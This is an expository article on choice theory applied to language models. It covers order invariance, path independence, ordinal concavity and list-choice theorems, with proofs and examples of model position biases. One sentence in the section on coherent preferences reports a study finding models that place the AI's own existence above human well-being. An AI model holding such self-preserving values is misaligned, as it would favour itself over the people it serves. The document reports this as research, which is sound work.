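# Order-invariant and path-independent choice as a test of coherent preferences in language models

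## Menus, order invariance and path independence

Economists and philosophers use choice theory to work out which preferences, if any, would produce a given record of what a chooser took and what else was available. Researchers now apply this method to large language models. They ask a model to choose between job candidates, paint colours, gambles or states of the world, often thousands of times, and look for a pattern in the answers. Two conditions bear on whether such a pattern amounts to a preference. Order invariance requires the choice to stay the same when the options appear in a different order, and path independence requires the same when one large choice is split into several smaller ones.

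A model can fail both order invariance and path independence. In *Fragile Preferences*, Yin, Vardi and Choudhary (2025) asked GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, whether Eggshell White, Antique White or Ivory was the best colour for a child's room. They asked forty times in each of the six possible orders, with the model's randomness setting at zero. The model always chose the colour in the middle of the list, so reordering the colours could change its choice.

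Now suppose the model first chooses between two of the three, then between the winner and the third. When Yin and colleagues offered only Eggshell White and Antique White, the model chose whichever came second at least 98% of the time. So if Antique White is listed second, the model almost always chooses it, leaving Antique White and Ivory for the final choice. Yet the model chose Eggshell White when it saw Ivory, Eggshell White and Antique White together. Nobody ran the two choices as a single experiment, but once Antique White wins the first, the model can't end up with Eggshell White, whatever it chooses in the second.

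### Menus, lists and choice rules

A menu is the set of options available in one choice, and a list is a menu in a particular order. Curly brackets mark menus and round brackets mark lists, so {a, b, c} and {c, a, b} are the same menu, but (a, b, c) and (c, a, b) are different lists. Three options make seven non-empty menus and fifteen lists. Ten options make 1,023 menus and almost ten million lists.

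A choice function C picks exactly one option, C(S), from every non-empty menu S (Ertemel, 2026, *Directional Revision under Two-Horizon Deliberation*). In *Rationalizing Path-Independent Choice Rules*, Yokote, Hafalir and colleagues (2023) instead use a set-valued choice rule, which can select several options from a menu or none.

Alva and Doğan (2021), in *Choice and Market Design*, distinguish two meanings of a chosen set of several options. If the options are mutually exclusive, like candidates for a single post, the set is a shortlist, and the chooser is either indifferent between its members or has not finished choosing. If the options can be combined, as when a firm hires a team, the set is the final choice. Choosing from a menu also differs from preferring one menu to another, which the economist David Kreps modelled in 1979. As Yokote and colleagues describe his model, a decision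 maker values a menu for the flexibility it gives when later choosing a single item from it.

### Why order invariance comes first

A language model reads the options on a menu as text, in some order, so an experimenter observes a choice rule D on lists rather than on menus. D is order invariant if D(L) = D(L′) whenever the lists L and L′ contain the same options. In that case, we can define C(S) as the answer that every list of the options in S produces. If D is not order invariant, no such function C exists, because at least one menu has more than one answer. For example, GPT-4o-mini gives three different answers for the menu of three whites, depending on the order in which they are listed.

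Alva and Doğan make the same point more generally. In their widest model, a choice depends on a "state", which covers the available options and any other conditions at the time. The simpler model, where choice depends on the menu alone, is legitimate only if the state affects choice only through the menu. The order of a list is one such condition. An analyst who finds that order matters can keep it in the theory, as work on partition independence (path independence for lists) does, or can average over orders and study choice probabilities, but neither approach recovers a choice function on menus.

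Order matters much more often when the options are close. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) offered models pairs of options that differed in expected return and risk, showed each pair in both layouts, and counted how often a model chose the same position both times, and so a different option. This happened in none of 1,260 comparisons where one option was plainly better, in 14% where a higher return came with higher risk, and in 42% where the two options had equal utility on a scale inferred for the model. A model may therefore have a well-defined choice on many menus but not on others, mostly those where the options are nearly tied. Yin and colleagues deliberately picked colours of similar quality, so they tested the kind of menu where order is most likely to matter.

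### Path independence

The idea goes back to Kenneth Arrow, whose *Social Choice and Individual Values* (1951) asked how a society could combine its members' preferences into a single ranking. The economist James Buchanan objected that Arrow was demanding of a group the kind of consistency that belongs to individuals. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow’s Theorem*, Arrow replied in the second edition that a transitive ranking (one where a above b and b above c imply a above c) makes a collective choice independent of the path that leads to it. He left the remark undeveloped. A decade later Plott (1973), in *Path Independence, Rationality, and Social Choice*, gave it several exact formulations. The one that matters most here is

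C(X ∪ Y) = C(C(X) ∪ Y), for all menus X and Y.

The menu X ∪ Y contains everything in X or in Y. On the left side of the formula, the chooser picks from all of it at once. On the right, the chooser picks from X, discards the rest of X, and then picks again from what is left together with Y. For a choice function, C(X) on the right stands for the menu whose only member is the option chosen from X. Applying the formula again, to Y, gives C(X ∪ Y) = C(C(X) ∪ C(Y)), and Plott proved the two formulas equivalent.

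Path independence also has practical appeal. Yokote and colleagues give the example of a firm choosing among contracts. Without path independence, the set of contracts the firm ends up with can depend on the order in which it reviewed them. The firm may then regret earlier rejections, and whoever controls the order can favour one party.

The table shows what two choosers pick under every way of splitting a choice among a, b and c. One ranks a above b above c. The other has a cycle, preferring a to b, b to c, and c to a. Majority voting produces this cycle when three voters rank the options abc, bca and cab.

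| First choice | Winner then meets | Final choice with the ranking | Final choice with the cycle |
|---|---|---|---|
| a or b | c | a | c |
| b or c | a | a | a |
| a or c | b | a | b |

The ranked chooser ends with *a* on every path and also takes *a* from the full menu. The cyclic chooser can end with any of the three options, depending on the path, so at least two paths end with a different option from the one it takes from the full menu.

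### The result for single choices

A choice function on all non-empty menus of a finite set is path independent if and only if it always picks the highest-ranked available item according to a single strict ranking (a ranking without ties). Ertemel credits this result to Plott and proves it in a few lines. The argument below uses the formula above.

To prove one direction, suppose the chooser always takes the top-ranked item. If the top item of X ∪ Y is in X, it is also the top item of X, so the chooser picks it in the first round and it goes on to the second. If it is in Y, it enters in the second round. Either way, no other item in the second round ranks higher, so the chooser picks it, as it would from X ∪ Y directly.

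For the other direction, let C be path-independent, and say that x beats y when C({x, y}) = x. Since C picks exactly one option, every pair has a winner and a loser. Suppose there were a cycle in which x beats y, y beats z, and z beats x. Splitting {x, y, z} into {y, z} and {x} gives y in the first round and x in the second, so C({x, y, z}) = x. Splitting it into {x, z} and {y} gives z and then y, so C({x, y, z}) = y. C cannot have both values, so no such cycle exists. Hence if x beats y and y beats z, x must beat z, and the relation is a ranking.

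This ranking also determines choices from larger menus. Let x = C(S), and suppose some other y in S ranks above x. Since y is already in S, path independence gives C(S) = C(S ∪ {y}) = C({x, y}) = y, which contradicts C(S) = x. So x is the top-ranked item in S. The ranking is unique because the choices from pairs determine every comparison in it.

Order invariance and path independence together exclude most choice rules. With three options, there are 46,656 possible rules for choosing from lists. Only 24 of them are order invariant, and only 6 of those are also path independent, one for each ranking of the options. With four options, 24 of the 20,736 order-invariant rules are path independent.

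The result depends on the chooser picking exactly one option. A chooser who can shortlist more than one can be path independent even if its preferences don't form a ranking. Suppose it prefers a to c but is indifferent between a and b, and between b and c, perhaps because the differences are too small to notice. Let the shortlist contain every option that nothing else on the menu beats. The shortlist from {a, b, c} is then {a, b}, however the menu is split. No ranking fits these preferences, even one with ties, because if a tied with b and b tied with c, a would also have to tie with c. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Plott's analysis requires strict preference to be transitive, but not indifference. When the chosen set is a bundle, the counterpart of the ranking is a utility function over sets that satisfies a condition called ordinal concavity.

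### Coherent preferences

From here on, "coherent preferences" means choices that one stable ranking or one utility function explains, which choice theorists call rationalisable. A utility function gives each option a number, with higher numbers for preferred options. For a finite strict ranking, any numbers that decrease from the most preferred option to the least will do. *Utility Engineering* (Mazeika, Yin and colleagues, 2025) uses the phrase in nearly the same way, for preferences that are transitive and complete, where complete means that for every pair of options, either one is preferred or the two are tied.

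Preferences can be coherent without being good. A chooser that always takes the alphabetically first name on a menu satisfies both order invariance and path independence, but this would be a bad way to hire staff. Mazeika and colleagues found that preferences grew more coherent as models grew larger, and also that models held values the researchers considered shocking, in some cases placing the AI's own existence above human well-being. Coherence may, however, make bad preferences easier to detect.

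### Reading a choice off a language model

All this assumes that we can tell what a model chose. The usual method is a forced choice. Mazeika and colleagues describe two states of the world as Option A and Option B, ask the model which it would prefer, and tell it to reply with only the letter. *Incoherent Values?* (2026) uses that prompt for models with reasoning switched off. When reasoning is switched on, it lets the model write out its thinking and takes the letter from a final line.

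Forcing an answer guarantees that every list yields one option, as a choice function requires. But a model with no preference must still name an option, and may pick it because of its position in the list. *Mind the Gap* (2026) also tried a format with two more answers, one for equal preference and one for "depends" or "cannot decide". This format gives more information about ties, but C has no value for a list if the model doesn't choose an option from it.

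If the label A always comes first, a model that favours the letter A looks just like one that favours the first position. *Unveiling Selection Biases* (2024) therefore treated an option's symbol and position as separate factors, and measured sensitivity to each and to both together. Current protocols vary nearly everything at once. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) compares every pair in its datasets under random presentation orders, random labels and four wordings of the instructions, and samples each comparison repeatedly.

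Variation of this kind stops one quirk of presentation from deciding the result, but averaging over the variations can also hide a model's dependence on order. If the experimenter swaps the order of the options and pools the answers, a model that always answers "A" and a model that flips a coin both choose each option half the time. *When Counterbalancing Hides the Bias* (2026) reports this problem with Anthropic's Claude Opus on eight questions of taste, such as the choice of a café name. The pooled answers were close to even, and they could not distinguish indifference from a fixed habit without a separate record by position. A test of order invariance therefore has to keep the answers to each order separate. It also has to hold the wording fixed, because translating 18 dilemmas into English in the same work shifted the models' choice probabilities by about 0.20 on average.

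The last setting is temperature, which controls how random a model's sampled answers are. At temperature zero the model gives its most likely answer, so a single reply per list is close to being the value of a function. Replies can still vary, though, and Yin and colleagues occasionally saw this in every model they tested. *Language Models Give Group-Linked Fields the Wrong Weight* (2026) also warns of this variation. Its main analyses use one reply per prompt, at temperature zero for all models but one. A separate check on a DeepSeek model uses twenty replies per prompt at temperature 1 to estimate how often each choice occurs.

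The same model can behave very differently at temperature 0 and temperature 1. When offered Eggshell White and Antique White, GPT-4o-mini almost always chose the second option at temperature 0, but chose it in only 69 of 100 trials at temperature 1. At temperature 1, the model's choice can vary even when the list stays the same, so the experimenter measures a set of choice probabilities.

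## Choosing a set of items and the ordinal concavity theorem

A firm staffing a project, or a language model picking tools for a task, often chooses several items from one menu. If such a chooser maximises anything, it maximises the value of the whole set, because an item's value can depend on the others chosen with it. Yokote and colleagues proved which class of utility functions over sets corresponds to path-independent choice.

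The setting is a finite collection of items. A set-valued choice rule C assigns to each menu X a subset C(X), which may be empty or all of X. A utility function u assigns a number to every set of items, including the empty set ∅. It rationalises C if, for every menu X, C(X) has strictly higher utility than every other subset of X.

The formula for path independence, C(X ∪ Y) = C(C(X) ∪ Y), stays the same. Fujishige, Kojima and Yokote (2024) point out in *A Note on Ordinally Concave Functions* that it is enough to require this for menus X and Y with no items in common, so a tester can leave out overlapping menus.

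### Ordinal concavity

Write X − x + y for the set X after x leaves and y enters. A utility function u is ordinally concave if, for any two sets X and Y and any item x in X but not in Y, there is some y for which at least one of these holds:

1. u(X) < u(X − x + y)
2. u(Y) < u(Y + x − y)
3. u(X) = u(X − x + y) and u(Y) = u(Y + x − y)

Here y is either an item in Y but not in X, or nothing at all. If y is an item, it moves from Y to X in exchange for x; otherwise, x moves from X to Y and nothing replaces it. Either change makes each set more like the other original set. Ordinal concavity fails only if, for some X, Y and x, every available y lowers the utility of at least one set and raises neither.

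The word "concavity" comes from functions of numbers. If f is concave and two whole numbers are at least two apart, moving each one step towards the other never lowers the sum of f at the two numbers. Ordinal concavity instead compares each set's utility only with that same set's utility after the move, so it still holds after any rescaling that keeps the utilities in the same order.

Fujishige and colleagues prove that, under an ordinally concave utility function, a set is optimal whenever no neighbour is better, where a neighbour is any set that differs by one addition, one removal or one swap. A chooser who starts with nothing and keeps adding whichever item raises utility most, stopping when no addition helps, always ends at a best set. The number of sets this procedure has to evaluate grows with the square of the number of items, while the number of possible sets doubles with each new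 item.

The theorem can now be stated: a set-valued choice rule is path independent if and only if some ordinally concave utility function rationalises it.

### The two halves of path independence

The proof relies on two results that Mark Aizerman and Andrew Malishevski published in 1981. The first splits path independence into two simpler conditions.

The substitutes condition holds if removing other items from a menu never makes the chooser reject an item it had taken. In symbols, if Y ⊆ X, then C(X) ∩ Y ⊆ C(Y). Irrelevance of rejected options holds if removing items the chooser did not take leaves its choice unchanged, that is, if C(X) ⊆ Y ⊆ X, then C(Y) = C(X).

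Path independence implies both conditions. For irrelevance, if C(X) ⊆ Y ⊆ X, then C(X) = C(X ∪ Y) = C(C(X) ∪ Y) = C(Y). For the substitutes condition, if Y is part of X and Z is the rest, Plott's second formula gives C(X) = C(C(Y) ∪ C(Z)), so every item in C(X) is in C(Y) or C(Z). An item of Y that is in C(X) is not in Z, so it must be in C(Y).

For the converse, the substitutes condition implies that any item of X in C(X ∪ Y) is also in C(X), so C(X ∪ Y) lies inside C(X) ∪ Y. The chooser therefore rejects every item of X outside C(X) ∪ Y, and dropping these items doesn't change its choice. Hence C(X ∪ Y) = C(C(X) ∪ Y).

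The substitutes condition has the same formula as property α, which the economist Amartya Sen used in the theory of choice among single options. *The Luce Model, Regularity, and Choice Overload* (2025) states the same split in those terms, as property α plus an "Outcast condition", and credits it to Hervé Moulin. Applied to whole sets instead of items, property α requires that the best set remain the choice as long as it remains available. Every utility maximiser meets that requirement, so a chooser that violates irrelevance of rejected options has no utility function over sets. A violation of the substitutes condition is weaker evidence, because many utility functions produce such violations.

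### Every path-independent rule collects winners

Aizerman and Malishevski's second result describes what path-independent choosers look like. For each of them there is a list of strict rankings such that C(X) contains the top item of X in the first ranking, the top item in the second, and so on through the list. Conversely, any list of rankings defines a path-independent rule in this way. (The rankings leave out items that the chooser never takes.)

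*Affinely representable lattices, stable matchings, and choice functions* (2020) describes the chooser as a firm with several positions, each with its own ranking of workers. The same worker may rank first for two positions, so a firm with five positions might hire only three people.

Alva and Doğan prove the result by removing items from the full menu one at a time until none remain. Each item removed must be one that the chooser takes from the items still on the menu. The order of removal is a ranking, and the full list consists of every ranking obtainable this way.

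These rankings reproduce the rule because the chooser takes an item a from a menu X exactly when at least one ranking places a at the top of X. Suppose first that a ranking does so. All of X was still present when a was removed, so the chooser took a from a menu containing X, and by the substitutes condition it also takes a from X. Conversely, suppose the chooser takes a from X, and let T be the largest menu from which it makes the same choice as from X. Some removal order reaches exactly T and removes a next. Since T contains X, this order ranks a above everything else in X.

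### A worked example

Suppose a chooser has two rankings, a, b, c and c, b, a, and takes the top item of each from any menu. It takes both items from every pair, because the rankings order them oppositely, but it takes only a and c from the full menu.

| Set | Choice when this set is the menu | Utility with a, b, c listed first | Utility with c, b, a listed first |
|---|---|---|---|
| {a} | {a} | 10 | 6 |
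| {b} | {b} | 8 | 8 |
| {c} | {c} | 6 | 10 |
| {a, b} | {a, b} | 11 | 9 |
| {a, c} | {a, c} | 12 | 12 |
| {b, c} | {b, c} | 9 | 11 |
| {a, b, c} | {a, c} | 11.75 | 11.75 |

Suppose the menu {a, b, c} is split so that the chooser sees {a, b} first. It keeps both, then drops b when c is added. It ends with {a, c}, the same set it would choose from the full menu. This test is easy because a first round with fewer than three items eliminates nothing. Adding a fourth item d, last in both rankings, makes the test harder. The chooser drops b from {a, b, c} in the first round, then chooses {a, c} from {a, c, d}, just as it does from all four items at once.

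The third column shows how Yokote and colleagues build a utility function from the rankings. The places in the first ranking are worth 9, 6 and 3 points, and those in the second are worth 3, 2 and 1. A set's utility is the points for its best item in the first ranking plus the points for its best item in the second, so {a, b} gets 9 for a and 2 for b, which makes 11. The empty set gets 0. A small penalty, here a quarter of a point, is subtracted for each item that the chooser would discard if the set were the menu. In this example, the penalty applies only to {a, b, c}.

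For n items and m rankings, the item in place r of ranking i is worth

v = (n + 1 − r) · n^(m − i).

The utility of a set is the sum, over all rankings, of the highest v among its items, minus ε for each item the chooser would discard, where ε is positive and smaller than 1/n.

### Both directions of the proof

Suppose first that an ordinally concave function u rationalises C. Irrelevance of rejected options follows, as it does for any utility function. If the substitutes condition failed, some item x would be in A = C(X) but not in B = C(X − z), where z is another item in X. Ordinal concavity, applied to A, B and x, would then give a y for which A − x + y is better than A, or B + x − y is better than B, or both utilities stay the same. But A − x + y is a subset of X, whose only best subset is A, and B + x − y is a subset of X − z, whose only best subset is B. All three cases are therefore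 impossible, so the substitutes condition holds and C is path independent.

Suppose that C is path independent and u is built from its rankings as above. Earlier rankings dominate later ones because moving up one place in ranking i adds n^(m − i) points, while falling from first to last in every later ranking subtracts a total of one point less than that. The penalties total less than one point, so they cannot reverse the comparison.

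The function u rationalises C because C(X) has higher utility than every other subset Z of X. If Z lacks at least one of the winners, C(X) scores higher on the first ranking whose winner is missing and equally on all earlier rankings, so it has the higher utility. If Z contains all the winners and some extra items, the two sets tie on every ranking, but u penalises the extra items, so Z has lower utility.

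The last step is to show ordinal concavity. Let X and Y be sets, and let x be an item in X but not in Y. If the chooser would reject x from X, then removing x avoids a penalty and loses nothing, so X improves. If the chooser would take x, then x is the top item of X in at least one ranking. If Y contains an item y ranked above x in the first such ranking, replacing x with y improves X. Otherwise, adding x to Y improves Y.

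One of the two sets always strictly improves under the constructed function, so the third clause of the definition is unnecessary for it. Yokote and colleagues prove that their theorem also holds without that clause, and under a weaker condition that requires only that one of the two sets not get worse. They prefer the three-clause version because fast maximisation methods exist for it and many utility functions already used in applications satisfy it.

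### Many utilities fit the same choices

The last column of the table comes from the same construction with c, b, a as the first ranking. Both columns yield identical choices, yet {a} is better than {c} in one and worse in the other. No menu can show which of the two the chooser prefers, because whenever it could take either a or c alone, it takes both. An experimenter who wants to know which single item the chooser prefers has to ask for exactly one, which is a different choice problem.

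Like the utilities, the rankings are not unique. Taking the full menu apart gives four rankings: a, b, c; a, c, b; c, a, b; and c, b, a. Together they produce the same choices as the two we started with. According to Alva and Doğan, their procedure finds every ranking that can appear in any such list, though a shorter list may produce the same choices.

A utility function can fit path-independent choices without being ordinally concave. For example, a chooser might always take the single highest available item in the ranking a, b, c. Utilities of 3, 2 and 1 for {a}, {b} and {c}, 0 for the empty set, −100 for every pair and −10 for {a, b, c} rationalise its choices. Moving c from {a, b, c} to {b} lowers the first set's utility from −10 to −100 and the second's from 2 to −100. Ordinal concavity fails because {b} has no item that {a, b, c} lacks, so nothing can be moved back in exchange. Yokote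 and colleagues note more generally that the utilities of never-chosen sets can fall without affecting any choice. If a utility function fitted to a model's choices isn't ordinally concave, the choices may still be path independent, since the theorem shows only that some ordinally concave function fits.

### Conflicting rankings pass

Path independence does not show that a chooser of sets has one ranking of the items. The rule in the table came from two exactly opposite rankings, but a chooser that ranks the items a, c, b and takes the best two would follow the same rule, so choices among three items cannot distinguish the two explanations. Alva and Doğan study rules of the second kind, which fill a fixed number of places from the top of a single priority order.

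The conflict can become visible with four items. Suppose a firm has a writing post and a design post. It ranks the candidates c, a, b, d for writing and d, b, a, c for design. From {a, b, c} it hires c to write and b to design, rejecting a. From {a, b, d} it hires a to write and d to design, rejecting b. The firm takes b over a when c is present and a over b when d is present, so no single ranking of the candidates can explain both decisions. The rule is still path independent, by Aizerman and Malishevski's result.

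Such a chooser has coherent preferences by the definition used here, because one utility function over sets explains all its choices. But that function need not come from a single purpose. A language model with several latent rankings could pass the test by choosing the top item from each.

### Complements fail

A left shoe and a right shoe illustrate the opposite case. Suppose the pair has utility 10, each shoe alone has utility −1 because it takes up space, and the empty set has utility 0. A chooser with these utilities takes both shoes when both are available and refuses either one alone. If the shoes are offered one at a time, it refuses each and ends up without the pair it would have chosen from the full menu.

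This chooser satisfies irrelevance of rejected options but violates the substitutes condition, because it stops choosing the left shoe once the right shoe is gone. Its utility also has a false peak at the empty set, where adding any one item lowers utility but adding both shoes raises it substantially.

Two agents can fail to reach a stable agreement even when the dependence between contracts runs only one way. In an example from *Revealed Preferences for Matching with Contracts* (2019), one agent takes contract a on its own but takes b only together with a. The other takes whichever contract is offered alone, and only b when both are offered. If they have no contract, both agents want to add a, and once they have a, both want b. They can't settle on b alone, because the first agent refuses it, or on both contracts, because the second would drop a.

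Complementary items don't violate path independence if each is worth taking by itself. Yokote and colleagues give a utility function with 0 for the empty set, 1 for either of two items and 3 for both. The items are worth more together than separately, yet the function is ordinally concave, and the chooser takes whatever is available. For path independence to fail, there must be an item that the chooser takes alongside others but refuses without them.

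A single violation of path independence on sets therefore rules out an ordinally concave utility, even in data covering only some menus, but it doesn't rule out utility maximisation. To test for utility maximisation, a tester can separately check irrelevance of rejected options, the part of path independence that every utility maximiser satisfies.

### Counting the rules on three items

To gauge how demanding the test is, we can start by counting the rules on three items that always take at least one. A one-item menu allows one choice, each of the three pairs allows three (either item or both), and the full menu allows seven, so there are 3 × 3 × 3 × 7 = 189 rules.

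The path-independent ones can be counted by the size of the choice from the full menu.

If the chooser takes all three items, the substitutes condition makes it take both items from every pair. That leaves one rule.

If the rule takes two of the three items, say a and b, it must also take both from {a, b}. It must take a from {a, c} and b from {b, c}, and in each case it may also take c. This gives 2 × 2 = 4 rules for each rejected item, and any of the three items can be the rejected one, so there are 12 such rules.

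If a rule takes only one item from {a, b, c}, say a, irrelevance of rejected options requires it to take only a from {a, b} and from {a, c}. It can take b, c, or both from {b, c}. Any of the three items could be the one taken from the full set, so there are 9 such rules.

The total is 1 + 12 + 9 = 22. The table compares this with two looser standards.

| Items taken from the full menu | All rules | Irrelevance of rejected options holds | Some utility function fits | Path independent |
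|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three | 27 | 27 | 25 | 1 |
| Two | 81 | 27 | 27 | 12 |
| One | 81 | 9 | 9 | 9 |
| Total | 189 | 63 | 61 | 22 |

Only two of the 63 rules that satisfy irrelevance have no utility function. Both take everything from the full menu but choose in a cycle from the pairs. One takes only a from {a, b}, only b from {b, c} and only c from {a, c}, so {a} would need a higher utility than {b}, {b} a higher utility than {c}, and {c} a higher utility than {a}, which is impossible. The other makes the opposite choice from each pair. For the remaining 61 rules, the comparisons implied by the choices contain no cycle, so each rule has a utility function over sets.

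Of these 61 utility-maximising rules, 39 fail path independence, so with three items the test rejects nearly two thirds of coherent rules. It passes about 12% of all rules. These shares give every rule equal weight, which makes them a poor guide to the choosers one is likely to meet. With four items, a rule is far less likely to pass by accident, since the same method of counting gives 485 path-independent rules out of 26,254,935, or about one in 54,000.

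### Why diminishing returns are not enough

A more familiar condition for goods that replace one another is submodularity: the extra utility from adding an item never grows as the set it joins gets larger. It is natural to expect this to guarantee the substitutes condition. Yokote and colleagues show that it doesn't, with these utilities:

| Set | ∅ | {x} | {y} | {z} | {x, y} | {x, z} | {y, z} | {x, y, z} |
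|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Utility | 0 | 10 | 20 | 100 | 0 | 105 | 102 | −100 |

The function is submodular. For instance, x adds 10 to the empty set, 5 to {z}, −20 to {y} and −202 to {y, z}. The chooser takes {x, z} from the full menu, for a utility of 105. If z disappears, it takes {y} and drops x, which breaks the substitutes condition. This happens because z reduces what y adds from 20 to 2 but what x adds only from 10 to 5, so y is the better addition only when z is absent.

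Splitting the choice then leaves the chooser with less utility. It keeps y from {x, y}, and when z arrives it ends with {y, z}, worth 102 instead of 105. Diminishing returns limit how much each item adds, but a third item can still change how the other two rank.

M♮-concavity is a stronger condition than ordinal concavity. It uses the same moves but requires that the sum of the two utilities not fall. Economists know it in another form as the gross substitutes condition, which concerns how demand responds to prices. M♮-concavity guarantees path independence, but it is stronger than necessary. Every path-independent rule has an ordinally concave utility, but some have no M♮-concave one.

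### The law of aggregate demand

A path-independent chooser can choose fewer items when the menu grows. Suppose a chooser takes only x whenever x is available, and otherwise takes everything. It takes two items from {y, z} but one from {x, y, z}. Yokote and colleagues use this rule as an example of path independence without the law of aggregate demand, which requires that the number of chosen items never fall when the menu expands. Of the 22 path-independent rules on three items, 19 satisfy the law. The other three all have this form, with x, y or z as the item taken alone whenever it is available.

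Their second theorem is that a choice rule satisfies both conditions if and only if it is rationalised by a utility function that has both ordinal concavity and size-restricted concavity. Size-restricted concavity requires that, for any two sets of different sizes, some item found only in the larger set can be moved to the smaller one so that, as before, at least one set improves or both keep the same utility.

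The law simplifies testing when the experimenter fixes the number of items to choose. If the instruction is to take exactly two items, or everything when the menu has fewer than two, the number chosen never falls as the menu grows. Alva and Doğan prove that under this law the substitutes condition alone implies path independence. It is therefore enough to remove options one at a time and check that every previously chosen item still on the menu is chosen again.

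### Taking several items or being undecided

In all these results, C(X) is a bundle, whereas older work on path independence mostly treated it as a shortlist. *Mathematics of Plott choice functions* notes that Plott regarded path independence as a way to weaken the rationality condition, and that for a long time theorists considered only rules that never return an empty set. An empty shortlist is odd if someone must eventually pick an item, but an empty bundle is normal if nothing on the menu is worth buying.

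The formula for path independence is the same under both readings, but the preferences behind it are over sets in the first and over single items in the second. The rule with rankings a, b, c and c, b, a illustrates the difference. As a decision to take several items, it fits a chooser with room for two. As a shortlist, it is puzzling, because neither a nor c beats b in a pair, yet b is not chosen when both are present. Sen's property γ forbids this pattern by requiring that an item chosen from each of two menus also be chosen from their union. *The Luce Model, Regularity, and Choice Overload* cites a result that path independence and γ together make the underlying strict preference transitive. Under the older shortlist reading, then, path independence alone does not guarantee that the chosen items are the ones that nothing else beats.

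A prompt has to make clear whether the model should choose a combination of items or a shortlist from which one will be picked. If the prompt is "Select the suitable candidates" and the model answers {a, c}, it may mean that both should be hired or that it can't choose between them. The ordinal concavity theorem applies only to the first kind of answer.

A chooser of sets can also be undecided between whole sets, such as two equally good teams. A rule that returns one set per menu cannot record this. *Properties of Path-Independent Choice Correspondences* (Bando, Imamura and Kawase, 2025) extends path independence to rules that return every tied set, because breaking ties often introduces inefficiency in matching problems. Fujishige and colleagues prove a related result for ordinally concave utilities with ties. They show that whichever best set the chooser keeps from X, at least one best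 set of X ∪ Y is still available in the second round. Splitting the choice may therefore change which tied set the chooser ends up with, but it need not lower the utility.

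## Choosing one item from an ordered list

The ordinal concavity theorem concerns menus, which are unordered, but a prompt presents its options as a list. Rubinstein and Salant (2006), in *A model of choice from lists*, developed choice theory for lists with human choosers in mind, such as a job seeker who receives offers one after another or a shopper who reads products from the top of a page. They model the chooser as a rule D that selects exactly one item from every list and may select different items from (a, b) and (b, a). They asked what remains of rational choice if the order of a list may affect the choice but splitting the list into parts may not.

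### Splitting a list and deleting from it

Cut a list into two consecutive parts, L₁ and L₂. Choose from each part, then choose between the two winners, with the winner of L₁ still in front. A chooser is partition independent if this always ends at the item it takes from the uncut list:

D(L₁, L₂) = D(D(L₁), D(L₂)).

The formula applies to only one order of the items at a time, so a chooser that always takes the first item satisfies it. Such a chooser takes the list's first item from its part, then takes it again because it comes first among the items chosen from each part.

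Applying the formula repeatedly gives D(a, b, c, d) = D(D(D(a, b), c), d). A partition-independent chooser can therefore go through a list by comparing its current choice with the next item and keeping the winner. Its choices from pairs, in both orders, determine all its other choices. With ten items, its choices from 90 two-item lists determine its choices from almost ten million lists.

Irrelevance of rejected options also applies to lists, as long as deleting an item leaves the others in order. This condition is only one of the two that make up path independence when a chooser can select a set of items, but Rubinstein and Salant prove that it is equivalent to partition independence when a chooser takes exactly one item from a list.

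Suppose that deleting rejected items never changes the choice, and that the chooser takes x from the full list. If x is in L₂, deleting L₁ leaves L₂, and the chooser still takes x. Deleting everything except x and the winner of L₁ leaves a list of two, from which the chooser also takes x. The two-stage choice is therefore x as well. If x is in L₁, the same argument works with the two parts exchanged.

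Suppose a partition-independent chooser picks x from a list in which another item, y, appears later. Let P be the part of the list before y, and Q the part after y.

- Cut the list just before y. The final winner x occurs only in P, so the chooser takes x from P.
- Cut it just after y. Since x wins and is not in Q, the chooser takes x when x stands in front of the winner of Q.

Without y, the list is P followed by Q. The chooser takes x from P and then takes x over the winner of Q, so deleting y does not change the choice. If y comes before x, the same argument works with the order reversed.

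A tester can therefore look for the same fault either by splitting a list and running the rounds separately or by deleting a rejected option and asking again. The second method takes only one further question.

### A ranking with ties

The main theorem describes every partition-independent chooser. Each has a ranking in which items may tie, and each group of tied items has a label, "first" or "last", which may differ between groups. From any list, the chooser takes the highest-ranked item. If several items tie for highest, it takes the first or last of them in the list, according to their group's label. Rubinstein and Salant give the example of an employer who grades all the candidates and hires the one with the top grade or, if several share it, the one who applied first (or the one interviewed last).

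The proof begins with pairs. When the chooser is shown (a, b) and then (b, a), there are four possible results. It can choose a both times or b both times, in which case the chosen item beats the other. It can also choose the first item in the list both times, which we call a first-tie, or the last item both times, which we call a last-tie.

Ties must be transitive. Suppose a and b have a first-tie, and so do b and c. Given (a, b, c), the chooser takes b from (b, c) and then a from (a, b), so it takes a from the whole list. Deleting the rejected b leaves (a, c), from which it must still take a. The same steps applied to (c, b, a) show that it takes c from (c, a). It takes whichever of a and c comes first, so they also have a first-tie. The argument for last-ties is the same in reverse.

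Unlike path independence for shortlists, path independence for lists requires ties to be transitive. This rules out a common kind of order effect. In one of Rubinstein and Salant's examples, a chooser holds an item and replaces it only if the next one is better by more than a fixed bonus. Suppose three items are worth 1, 2 and 3, and the bonus is 1.5. From the list (1, 2, 3), the chooser keeps 1 over 2, then swaps it for 3. If we cut the list after the first item, the chooser keeps 2 from (2, 3), then keeps 1 from (1, 2), and ends with the worst item.

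In this example, position outweighs a small difference in value, but not two small differences added together. A chooser that adds 1.5 to the value of the first item in the list makes the same choices here and fails in the same way. Partition independence therefore rules out much of what people would ordinarily call a mild position bias. This restriction matters for language models because *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* found order effects concentrated among options of similar value.

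A chooser also cannot mix first-ties and last-ties within a group of tied items. Suppose a and b have a first-tie while b and c have a last-tie, and consider what the chooser takes from (a, c).

- If it takes a, look at the list (b, a, c). Starting from the left, it takes b from (b, a) and then c from (b, c). Starting from the right, it takes a from (a, c) and then b from (b, a).
- If it takes c, look at (a, c, b). Starting from the left, it takes c from (a, c) and then b from (c, b). Starting from the right, it takes b from (c, b) and then a from (a, b).

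Either way, two splits of one list end at different items, so the chooser isn't partition independent.

Similar arguments show that an item that beats one member of a tied group beats them all, and one that loses to a member loses to them all. The choices from pairs therefore give a ranking with ties. For a longer list, let x be the item the chooser takes. If we delete everything but x and one other item, the chooser still takes x, so nothing on the list beats x. If we instead delete everything that ranks below x, only x and the items tied with it remain. They all have the same label, and x must be the first or the last of them.

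Many position habits don't fit this description. In the colour experiment, GPT-4o-mini chose the middle of three whites, which no ranking with first or last labels can produce. Both permitted habits occur in language models. *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (2026) offered 30 models a short-term and a long-term option in both orders, and reports biases towards the first option as well as the last.

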